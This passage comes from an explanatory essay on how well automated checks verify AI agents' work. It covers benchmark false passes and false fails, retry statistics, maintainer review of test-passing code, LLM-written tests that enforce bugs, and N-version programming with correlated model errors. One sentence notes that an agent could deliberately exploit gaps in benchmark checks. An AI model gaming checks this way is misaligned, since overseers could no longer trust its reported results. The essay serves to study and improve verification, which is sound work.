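| Cancel unused subscriptions | Every account shows "canceled" | Family photos stored under one of them | Unlisted side effects |

For nearly every task in the table, a program can check something about the output, usually that it exists, adds up or has the right format. These checks are partial oracles, and they often can't establish whether the work serves its purpose.

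Users can fill some of the gaps in a request by stating more of their preferences. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for a personal assistant, compares the changes an agent makes with those in a reference solution. This works only if no other change would serve the user equally well, so the benchmark assumes that users state their preferences clearly. That assumption fails if, for example, a traveler forgets to say whether dawn departures are acceptable.

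### How much work lies on each side

The best available estimate comes from a labor economics paper, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026). It used language models to score 17,951 tasks from 894 occupations for how feasible it would be to train an AI system on each by reinforcement learning, in which the system learns from rewards. The tasks came from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in their jobs. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used a later release of O\*NET with 18,797 tasks and also ended up with 17,951 after dropping those without an importance rating.

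The main annotator, Gemini 3.8 Flash, first excluded the tasks it judged to require a physical body, which were 43.9% of the 17,893 tasks with valid scores. It scored the remaining 10,045 from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, including "verification method". On that dimension, a 1 means that only rare experts could judge the work, that they disagree, and that there is nothing to inspect, while a 10 means that a program can give a fully deterministic verdict.

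The non-physical tasks had a mean verification score of 5.2, with a standard deviation of 2.1 and quartiles of 3, 5 and 7. Only the score for how much a task varies from one instance to the next had a lower mean, at 4.4.

These figures also limit how many tasks can have scored 10. The variance is 2.1² = 4.41. The lowest quarter of tasks lies at least 2.2 points below the mean and contributes at least ¼ × 2.2² = 1.21. The highest quarter lies at least 1.8 points above it and contributes at least ¼ × 1.8² = 0.81. That leaves 2.39. If a share *p* of the tasks scored 10 instead of 7, they would add *p* × (4.8² − 1.8²) = 19.80*p*, so

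*p* ≤ 2.39 / 19.80 ≈ 0.12,

or about 0.13 if the published figures were rounded unfavorably.

Of every 100 tasks in the database, about 44 are physical, at most about seven have a fully mechanical check by the model's ratings, and at least 14 scored 3 or less. Most of the other 35 or so fall in between, and a program can probably check part of each. These shares count task descriptions rather than working hours, so a task that fills someone's day counts the same as one that comes up twice a year.

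A cruder calculation gives a similar result. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) sorted 12,464 O\*NET tasks into 18 activities. Record-keeping and carrying out prescribed procedures, which seem most likely to allow mechanical checks, make up 13% of the tasks. Another 20% involve teaching, advising, coordinating people or representing a client, where success depends largely on how other people respond.

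### Why the overall index does not measure checkability

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink combine the eight scores into an RL Feasibility Index. If *S̄* is a task's average score, its index is

(*S̄* − 1) / 9 × 100,

and physical tasks get zero. Verification is only one-eighth of the average. The other dimensions include how cheaply software can simulate the task's setting and whether an agent can use the necessary tools. A task with 2 for verification and 8 for everything else gets an index of 69, close to the average for the ten highest-ranked occupations, which runs from 70 to 76. A task with 10 for verification and 4 for everything else gets 42. Such extremes are probably uncommon, since a single common factor explains 69.0% of the variation in the scores. Still, the paper gives psychotherapy outcomes as an example of contested judgment, and mental health counselors end up above the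 median occupation on the index, no doubt partly because their work isn't physical.

The verification score is generous because annotators were told to take account of rubrics, model judges, and methods that researchers could plausibly achieve within five years. A task that scores 7 may therefore be one that a language model could grade in 2031 but a program cannot check now.

The scores also come from language models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink repeated the scoring with GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3. The three models' indices correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across individual tasks and at about 0.97 across whole occupations. Each pair of models agreed on whether a task was physical for 94% to 95% of tasks. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, with a mean index of 59.6 for non-physical tasks, against about 52 for the other two.

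These correlations are high partly because they include the physical tasks. Given the reported means and spreads, if two models' scores agreed only on which tasks were physical and were random for the rest, they would still correlate at about 0.8. The actual correlations are higher, so the scores also agree to some extent on digital tasks. But the paper reports agreement only for the whole index, and agreement could be lower for verification. It also doesn't compare the verification scores with human ones. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) built a different measure from O\*NET tasks, and its scores correlated at 0.806 with the average of four human coders on 200 tasks.

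### Benchmarks contain too little of this work

Programs alone judge about half of the agent benchmarks that Xu and colleagues list, but at most about 13% of digital tasks have a fully mechanical check, even by Gemini's lenient scoring. The gap is wide, although the comparison is rough because benchmarks and tasks are different units.

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that benchmark builders want evaluations they can run quickly, often and automatically, which restricts them to clean tasks with definite endings. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly notes that HCAST, a set of mostly software tasks for measuring how long a job an AI agent can complete, leaves out fuzzy tasks because they are hard to grade. According to the post, this bias is probably worst among long tasks, because people's longer software projects contain more fuzzy work. Researchers can also leave out fuzzy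 tasks on principle. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy report tasks without a deterministic check separately, so that no answer earns credit merely for being long or plausible.

Benchmark builders also test only the part of an activity that they can score. According to Hua and colleagues, benchmarks often reduce investigation to document retrieval or summarization, although an investigator must also select evidence and reconstruct what happened. A SWE-bench score doesn't separately measure how well an agent clarifies requirements, reviews code or plans a deployment.

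*Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, the sequel to *Benchmarking Real Work*, states that if agents had the same success rate on clean and fuzzy two-hour problems, it wouldn't matter to the results which kind a benchmark included.

Agents probably do worse on tasks that are hard to verify. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares models' time horizons, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify, the horizon appears to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. On tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, it is two or three times shorter than on METR's. These estimates imply a gap of 40 to 60 times. If an agent completes half of the easily checked tasks that take a person 40 hours, it would complete half of the randomly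 chosen tasks that take a person 40 minutes to an hour. These are one organization's rough estimates, and verification may not explain the whole gap. Elicit notes that progress has been fastest on tasks that are easy to verify and also need no new ideas.

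## If a result passes its check, how likely is it to be right?

That depends on how often the agent succeeds as well as how accurate the check is. Suppose a check accepts 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones, and an agent succeeds on 30% of its attempts. In 1,000 attempts, the agent produces 300 right results and 700 wrong ones. The check accepts 285 of the right results and 140 of the wrong ones, so 285 of the 425 accepted results, or 67%, are right. If the agent succeeds on only 5% of its attempts, the same check accepts about 48 right results and 190 wrong ones, so only 20% of accepted results are right.

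In general, let *p* be the share of attempts that succeed, *τ* the share of right results that the check accepts, and *f* the share of wrong results that it accepts. Then

P(right | pass) = *τp* / (*τp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

A pass multiplies the odds that a result is right by *τ*/*f*, which is 4.75 here. Reducing *f* usually helps more than raising *τ*. For the agent that succeeds 5% of the time, accepting every right result would raise the chance that a passing result is right from 20% to only 21%, while accepting 2% of wrong results instead of 20% would raise it to 71%.

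### Retrying until something passes

When a check rejects a result, the obvious response is to have the agent try again. But each attempt that passes is still right with the same probability, so retrying produces more accepted results without making them more reliable. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) gives an exact formula. If *s* = *τp* + *f*(1 − *p*) is the chance that one attempt passes, the chance of getting a right result from up to *N* attempts is

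*S_N* = (*τp* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

The first factor is the chance that an accepted attempt is right, which retries don't change. The second is the chance that at least one attempt passes, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. With ten attempts, the agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts produces at least one right result in 40% of cases, but the company receives a right result only 19% of the time and a wrong one 75% of the time. With a single attempt, the company would receive a wrong result 19% of the time.

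In practice, retrying can make accepted results less reliable because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent succeeds on 55% of attempts at half of its tasks and on 5% of attempts at the other half. After one attempt at each task, 67% of the accepted results are right, as before, and 28% of them come from the hard tasks. If the agent retries every task until something passes, half of the accepted results come from the hard tasks, and 53% of the accepted results are right.

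*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured the effect on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems with a limited set of tests and a more thorough one. Among solutions that passed the limited tests, a right one earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one incurred a penalty of 0 to 8. Even with no penalty for computation, the best maximum number of attempts was often below ten. When the penalty for a wrong solution exceeded the reward for a right one, the best number was sometimes zero. Proof checkers are an exception, because *f* is practically zero and retrying uses only computation.

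### How maintainers judged code that had passed its tests

In March 2026 METR published a study of whether software projects would accept agents' code that passes its tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for unfair tests. Four active maintainers of three repositories (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 code changes on 95 issues. Five AI models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the changes. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each change. The maintainers either accepted it or requested more work and gave a reason.

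The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human changes, which the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24.2 percentage points below their pass rates on the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR concludes that even after the adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

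The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn away good AI-written changes as often as good human ones, which is hard to verify. But METR got similar results with a lower standard, counting any change the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that standard. The gap also appeared in all three repositories, ranging from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest.

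Maintainers rejected some changes for code quality, for example because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. They rejected others because the change broke other code or didn't correctly fix the reported issue, and these are false passes even for someone who only wants working code. Claude Opus 4 did little better overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of its failures were only about code quality.

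METR also looked for false fails. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid change. METR hadn't chosen these changes at random, and even if it had, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

The study has other limits. Its newest model dates from September 2025, and later ones may do better. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after a review. But a company that accepts agents' work automatically gives them no reviewer feedback either, so that part of the design suits the question here. The reviewers lacked the projects' usual automated checks and may have recognized some of the human-written changes. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems with the agents' work, and doesn't claim that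 agents are incapable of mergeable work.

METR's smaller study from August 2025 had a worse result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks from two repositories. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and found none ready to merge, though only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of these four had a fault in its core function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, which METR told the maintainers in the later study not to require. The staff estimated that the four would take 26 minutes each to fix on average, while the tasks had taken the original developers an average of 1.3 hours.

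The two results are compatible. If half of all passing changes were mergeable, a random sample of four would contain no mergeable changes about 6% of the time. The tasks in the August study were also larger. The average human solution changed over 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

### Right results that fail

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the tasks (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark). The audit didn't cover the remaining 362 tasks in the benchmark.

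In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests depended on details of one particular solution. In one task, the goal is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for requirements that weren't in the task description. For example, the original developers had fixed three problems with a mathematical function in one change, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

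OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. A model that has memorized a fix may also have memorized the arbitrary name that the tests require, so a pass partly reflects memorization. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

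These figures look much worse than METR's one issue in 27. But OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model often failed, where flawed tests are probably most common, and it counted flawed tasks rather than wrongly rejected changes.

Checks on agents that operate a computer also produce false fails. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and found that the agent had succeeded in 10.7% of them. In one run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations from a forum, but the check didn't recognize its answer. In another 4.7% of the runs, the task itself was broken. For example, one agent had to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The rates varied by benchmark, and none of the 24 runs from WorkArena, which checks records in office software, had a wrong verdict.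 In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, experts reviewed 168 failed runs and found that nine had been wrongly marked as failures.

A false fail is easy to mistake for the agent's error. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own checks, 24 of which caused false fails. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. Some checks required more accuracy than the method specified in the task could achieve. The researchers now solve every case themselves by the specified method and record the remaining error.

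### Wrong results that pass

*Veritas* (November 2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found more false passes than false fails. The researchers ran the official checks on results they knew to be correct or incorrect. For τ²-bench, they made near-misses by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one value slightly, and they made correct variations by adding harmless steps. The table covers the five benchmarks whose checks are programs.

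| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam (professional work) | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong result or reject a right one |
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 146 | 33 accept a near-miss, and for 24 more the database check passes an agent that does nothing |
| DeepSWE (long software tasks) | 106 | 36 give full marks when a piece of the reference patch is missing |
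| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical tasks) | 33 | 6 accept a defective output |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 39 | 3 accept a defective output |

On the 33 τ²-bench tasks, the checks caught an average of 53% of the near-misses. On the other 24, the agent should leave the database unchanged, so comparing databases cannot distinguish a correct refusal from no reply at all. None of the τ²-bench checks rejected a harmless variation. In Agents' Last Exam, one program gives full marks even if every transaction belongs to an "unknown customer", because it compares only five totals. Another passes an analysis of survival times that uses random numbers instead of the data. An agent could exploit such gaps deliberately, but an honest mistake can also pass.

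SWE-bench Verified has tests that check too little as well as unfair ones. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a system that strengthens them by finding the code that the reference patch affects and generating tests that run it. The system then creates plausible but wrong patches that pass all of the tests so far, and writes new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (20%) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The researchers had first inspected the new tests and revised or removed those for 53 of the 500 tasks, because they were tied to the reference patch and would have failed some correct patches.

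*SWE-Proof* (2026), another audit, rejected 26.8% of the passing patches. It counted a patch as wrong if any new test gave different results for it and the reference, so the figure may include patches that differ in ways the issue permitted.

Tests can also miss errors because they examine parts of a program separately. In *GameEngineBench* (2026), 493 submissions passed every test of individual components and their combinations, but 209 of them failed a test of the whole running game.

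Other false passes come from checks that rely on a report instead of checking what actually changed. According to *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026), a tool in MedAgentBench, a clinical benchmark, reports that it has written to a patient's record when it has written nothing, and the check accepts that report as evidence.

### Tests written by a language model

Many developers now have a language model write their tests. If the model sees the code, its tests may check for what the code does instead of what the code should do. Suppose a company limits refunds to $100, but its code mistakenly allows refunds of up to $1,000. A model that reads the code may write a test that passes only if a $500 refund succeeds. The test will pass until someone corrects the limit, and its failure will then make the correction look like a bug.

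*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) measured how often tests written by a model enforce a fault in the code. The researchers took 145 past code changes from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and planted faults that the projects' own tests missed. A model saw the old code and the faulty new code, and wrote tests for the changed lines. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests passed only on the faulty version, and so enforced the fault. Only 2.4% to 4.8% failed on the faulty version and passed on the correct one. Most of the others passed on both versions or failed on both. The faults were small mechanical edits, so the rates for real bugs may differ.

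Test generation usually keeps a test only if it passes on the current code, so it would discard even the few tests that reveal a fault. Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests to count them. After several later code changes, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforce faults still passed only on the faulty version.

One remedy is to hide the code from the model and give it only the requirements. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote checks this way for ten real bugs, and their checks agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. But tests written from a description can still miss many faults. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write tests for 165 applications from their specifications, then planted faults that each violated one requirement. The strongest agent's tests caught just over half of the faults. Access to a working version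 of the program didn't help, which suggests the agents had trouble choosing what to test.

The checks that *Veritas* generates without seeing a solution have the opposite weakness, in that they reject too much right work. On Terminal-Bench they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, and at most 11% of the altered outputs that the official tests reject. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a result is right by about 4, nearly as much as a pass from the imaginary check that accepts 95% of right results and 20% of wrong ones.

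### Measuring a check's error rates

Probes like those in *UI-Mate* can also quickly estimate a check's error rates. The share of planted faults that pass estimates how often the check accepts wrong results, and the share of harmless variations that fail estimates how often it rejects right ones. A test that rejects everything would catch every planted fault, so *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) excludes any test that rejects the correct version before counting the faults caught.

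Some planted errors are harmless, so someone has to examine those that pass. On Terminal-Bench, *Veritas* produced 133 variants by cutting the reference solutions short or corrupting their output. The official tests accepted 44 of them (33%), but 34 of those 44 still met every requirement of the task. If all 89 rejected variants were wrong, the tests accepted 10 of 99 wrong results, a false-pass rate of about 10%.

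The estimate also depends on who chooses the faults. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) examines a test suite that had passed the code its builders believed was correct and failed the code they believed was broken. An outside reader who had not designed the test cases then specified ten new faults, and the suite caught five. The test cases never triggered three of the missed faults, and the other two corrupted internal data that no check could observe.

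Agents may make errors that nobody thinks to plant, so a company should also have people review a random sample of real results, both passes and fails. Suppose a check has accepted 425 of 1,000 results and rejected 575. Reviewers examine 100 from each group and find 33 wrong results among the passes and three right ones among the fails. Applying these shares to the full groups gives the following estimates.

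| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 285 | 140 |
| Failed | 17 | 558 |

The check therefore accepts about 285/302 = 94% of right results and 140/698 = 20% of wrong ones. These estimates are rough, because with 33 errors in 100 reviewed passes, the true share of wrong results among the passes could plausibly be from 25% to 43%. Estimating both rates requires reviewing both passes and failures. Dong and colleagues sampled only failed runs, so they couldn't estimate false passes. Reviewers make mistakes too, and the company can estimate how often they reject good work by including some results it knows to be right, as METR did with the human changes.

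Showing that errors are rare takes more reviews. If reviewers find no errors in *n* passing results, the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong ones is about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than 1% of its accepted results are wrong, a company must therefore review about 300 of them and find no errors.

The company also needs to measure again when it changes the agent. Iyengar found that tests for programming problems accept a larger share of wrong solutions from more capable models. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models' passing solutions are wrong more often. Both can be true because weaker models produce many more wrong solutions. If *f* rises from 20% to 30% with a new model and *τ* stays at 95%, a pass multiplies the odds by about 3.2 instead of 4.75.

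## Can a second, independent answer replace a missing correct answer?

Suppose an agent reports that customers owe a company $412,300 in overdue invoices, and nobody knows the right total. The company could have a second agent work out the total separately and compare the two figures. Davis and Weyuker proposed this kind of check for software in 1981. They called the second version a pseudo-oracle, and it has to be independent of the first, so a different team might write it, perhaps in another programming language. Barr and colleagues express the check as a condition on two versions, *f*₁ and *f*₂, that receive the same input and return *o*₁ and *o*₂. The pseudo-oracle accepts if

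*f*₁ ≠ *f*₂ and *o*₁ = *o*₂.

If the question has only one right answer and the two answers differ, at least one is wrong, but someone may have to investigate both to find out which. Agreement is harder to interpret, because both answers may be right or both may contain the same mistake.

When two programs disagree, it sometimes doesn't matter which one is wrong. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes the flap controls of the Airbus A310, where two programs run on different processors. If their outputs differ by more than a set amount, the system disconnects and backup procedures take over. On the railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red. Similarly, if two answers about a refund disagree, a company can hold the payment until a person has looked at it.

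With three or more versions, a program can take a vote. This is N-version programming, in which *N* separately written versions run on the same input and the system uses the majority's output. Let *m*(*o*) be the number of versions, out of *k*, that return the output *o*. Barr and colleagues' check accepts if

max *m*(*oᵢ*) ≥ *t*.

Setting *t* = *k* requires all the versions to agree. For a majority, Barr and colleagues set *t* to *k*/2, rounded up. That works when *k* is odd, but with four versions it gives 2, so a two-against-two split would pass. A majority needs more than *k*/2. Satisfying the formula also shows only that enough versions agree with each other, so a company that wants to accept one particular agent's answer must check that it is the answer they agreed on.

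### What a second version costs

Writing a program twice costs about twice as much, and every later change to the requirements may have to be made in both versions. Patel and Hierons review several ways to save money. The second version doesn't have to run fast, so its developers can use whatever language is quickest to write. An older version of the same system, or another product that does the same job, may also serve as the second version.

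Some software already contains two ways to do the same thing, so their results can be compared. *Cross-Checking Oracles from Intrinsic Software Redundancy* (Carzaniga, Goffi and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from Guava, a Google code library. One Guava method adds a single value to a collection and another adds a list of values, so adding a list of one should have the same effect as the first method. Doctoral students found 529 such equivalences in about 40 hours of reading documentation. The comparison is useless if one method just calls the other. Similarly, the total in a company's sales report may match its accounts only because someone copied it from them.

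Language models have made second versions much cheaper. For many agent tasks, a second answer costs only another run.

### Comparing compilers

Comparing independent answers can work well for testing compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer maker DIGITAL generated random C programs and gave each one to several compilers. If the compiled versions behaved differently, one of the compilers might have a bug. Nobody had to work out in advance what a random program should print, so the team could run millions of tests and have people examine only the differences.

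A person still had to decide which compiler was wrong, and a typical random program was 500 to 600 lines of gibberish. The system therefore deleted statements and simplified expressions as long as the compilers' results still differed. This often took 10,000 or more compilations, but it reduced the program to a few lines that a person could judge.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, extended the method with a program generator called Csmith. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, two widely used compilers. GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to delay a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, including one version of GCC that produced code in which 1 was greater than 255.

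Two compilers can also give different results when both are right. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior, where a program has no set meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose. Csmith generates only programs that avoid undefined behavior and don't depend on unspecified behavior. Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number calculated from its variables, so results can be compared exactly, but only between machines that use the same integer sizes.

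Compilers suit this method because many independent ones already exist, they follow the same written standard, and a computer can run them and compare their outputs in seconds. Their errors seem to be fairly independent. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, which they attribute to differences in how compilers represent a program internally. But they examined only programs on which some compiler disagreed, so they would have missed any mistake that all the compilers made.

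### Checking a rebuilt program against the original

Differential testing also works when an old program is the reference for its replacement. McKeeman suggests it for companies that retire a compiler and need the new one to behave the same way. The comparison flags every result that differs from the old program's, including those where the new program is right.

By October 2026, hobbyists were using AI agents on a large scale to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, which used to take volunteer teams years. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits agents because a program can automatically check the result against the original. If the rebuilt source code compiles to identical machine code, it will behave like the original on every input, which no number of test runs could establish. If the machine code differs and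 the two games match only in the behavior tested, they may still differ in situations that nobody tried. Neither comparison shows whether a person can understand the rebuilt code.

### Do separate versions make separate mistakes?

The case for trusting agreement depends on independently written programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th, heavily tested version.

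The programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If program *i* fails with probability *pᵢ* and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on a given input is

*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇),

and the chance that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × Σ *pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*).

Two or more programs should therefore fail together with probability 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or on about 127 of the million inputs, but two or more failed on 1,255. On two of those inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed.

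Some students made the same reasoning errors. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0° or 180°, and more than one student forgot the 180° case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the students' mathematics rather than to the specification. The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several of them.

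Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answer in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own published experiments, although one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. They also point to a NASA-led study of 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended. That study, in which one of the critics took part, also found that failures were not independent.

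Mark Joseph, one of the former students, raised an objection that matters more for checking agents, which is that two programs can fail on the same input but give different wrong answers, so a vote won't select either. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but someone deciding whether to accept an answer can decline when the programs disagree. For that purpose, the 1,255 shared failures are an upper limit on how often two programs could have agreed on a wrong result.

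Voting also helped despite the shared faults. On average, a single program failed with probability 0.0007 and a group of three with probability 0.00004, about 17 times lower. If the programs had failed independently, the probability for three would have been around 3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015, less than a twentieth of the actual figure.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), coding agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the original specification, 23 in each of three languages. The table gives the number of inputs, out of a million, on which two or more programs failed.

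| Programs | Expected if failures were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1980s) | 127 | 1,255 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but in Pascal and Rust they failed together about 70 times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The three actual counts are almost the same, which suggests that mostly the same inputs caused failures in every language. Writing the second version in another language may therefore do little to prevent shared mistakes. Still, shared failures affected only about 0.04% of inputs, and the agents were solving a small, precisely specified problem that has been in print for 40 years.

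In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied how more than 350 models answered ordinary questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. A company that pairs the two best available models may therefore get less independence than it expects.

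### What an agreed answer is worth

Suppose two versions are each wrong 10% of the time, and whenever both fail they give the same wrong answer. If their failures are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. When they agree, the answer is right 98.8% of the time (0.81/0.82).

Now suppose that both fail together 6% of the time. Each is then wrong alone in 4% of cases, which leaves 86% in which both are right. An agreed answer is right with probability 0.86/0.92 = 93.5%. In general, if each version is wrong with probability *e* and both are wrong together with probability *q*,

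P(right | agree) = (1 − 2*e* + *q*) / (1 − 2*e* + 2*q*).

| Both wrong | Versions agree | Agreed answer is right | Share of one version's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 82% | 98.8% | 90% |
| 6% | 92% | 93.5% | 40% |
| 10% (always together) | 100% | 90.0% | 0% |

As the versions share more of their mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If this raises the agreement rate from 82% to 92%, a manager might well conclude that the agents have improved.

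A company also can't work out the error rate from the disagreements. The versions in the second row disagree in 8% of cases, but two versions that were each wrong 4% of the time and never together would also disagree in 8% of cases, and every answer they agreed on would be right. From a disagreement rate of 8%, the company can conclude only that the versions are wrong at least 4% of the time on average. To find out how often the versions are wrong together, people have to review a random sample of the answers on which they agreed. In the 6% case, a sample of 100 would contain six or seven wrong answers.

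The calculation is pessimistic where wrong answers can differ. If the two versions are both wrong 6% of the time but give the same wrong answer in only 60% of those cases, an agreed answer is right with probability 0.86/0.896 = 96.0%. How often wrong answers match depends partly on how many answers are possible. If two agents both misjudge whether a customer has already received a refund, they must agree, because only one wrong answer is possible. But agents that make separate slips adding up 300 invoices will rarely arrive at the same wrong total. A match to the cent is therefore good evidence against separate slips, but not against a shared mistake, such as including canceled invoices.

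### Making two agents more independent

Running the same agent twice exposes only the errors that vary between runs. Patel and Hierons recommend that versions of a program differ in team, algorithm, platform and programming language. For agents, the equivalents are different models, sources, tools and wordings of the request. The most useful difference depends on which mistake the company wants to catch. If some payments may be missing from the accounts, one agent can total the overdue invoices from the accounting system while the other compares the original invoices with the bank's records. A second model that reads the same accounts would miss the same payments.

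The wording of the request matters because a mistake in it affects every agent that receives it. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier experiment that used three specifications in different notations. The same person wrote all three, so their independence was "syntactic only". A language model's paraphrase of a request has the same weakness. If the original omits the instruction to exclude disputed invoices, the paraphrase will too. Instead, two people who know why the company wants the figure could each write a request without seeing the other's. If the agents then disagree, both may have followed their requests exactly, in which case the company learns that its question was ambiguous.

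The second agent also shouldn't see the first one's answer. An agent that receives an answer and confirms it is acting as a model judge, and it may accept a mistake that it wouldn't have made itself.

Comparison is easiest when the agents return facts in a fixed format. Two accurate summaries of a contract will use different words, but a program can compare the parties, dates and amounts if each agent lists them in separate fields. When the task is to change a database, each agent can work in its own copy, because two agents working in the live system could pay the same refund twice. A program can then compare the two final states. It should ignore details that may legitimately differ, such as the time of each entry or the wording of a note.

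Comparing two numerical answers requires a tolerance, because two correct programs can round differently. Knight and Leveson gave all their students the same function for comparing decimals, since tiny differences in an earlier experiment had looked like failures. But a tolerance suited to scientific measurements could hide a missing $50 invoice in a total of $412,300.

Separate code can also recompute an agent's figures from the raw records, as Tian and colleagues' checking programs do. This catches arithmetic and copying errors, but not a wrong convention that both calculations use, such as dividing a baseline by 240 when the company's rule is to divide by 235.

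When two totals differ, the company can use McKeeman's method of shrinking the problem. A program compares the totals for each customer, and then the invoices of the customers whose totals differ. The person who decides which total is right may then have to read only one invoice.

### When comparison misleads

Suppose a company asks two agents whether it should expand into Canada, and one recommends opening a store there while the other recommends selling online first. Both memos may be good, so the disagreement doesn't show that either is wrong. If the agents had agreed, they might have done so only because both models tend to give cautious advice. Csmith's designers could avoid programs with more than one acceptable result, but the company needs a recommendation even if more than one would be acceptable. It can still compare the factual claims in the two memos, such as the size of the market,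 competitors' prices and the cost of a lease. If one agent puts the market at $40 million and the other at $400 million, someone should find out why before reading either recommendation.

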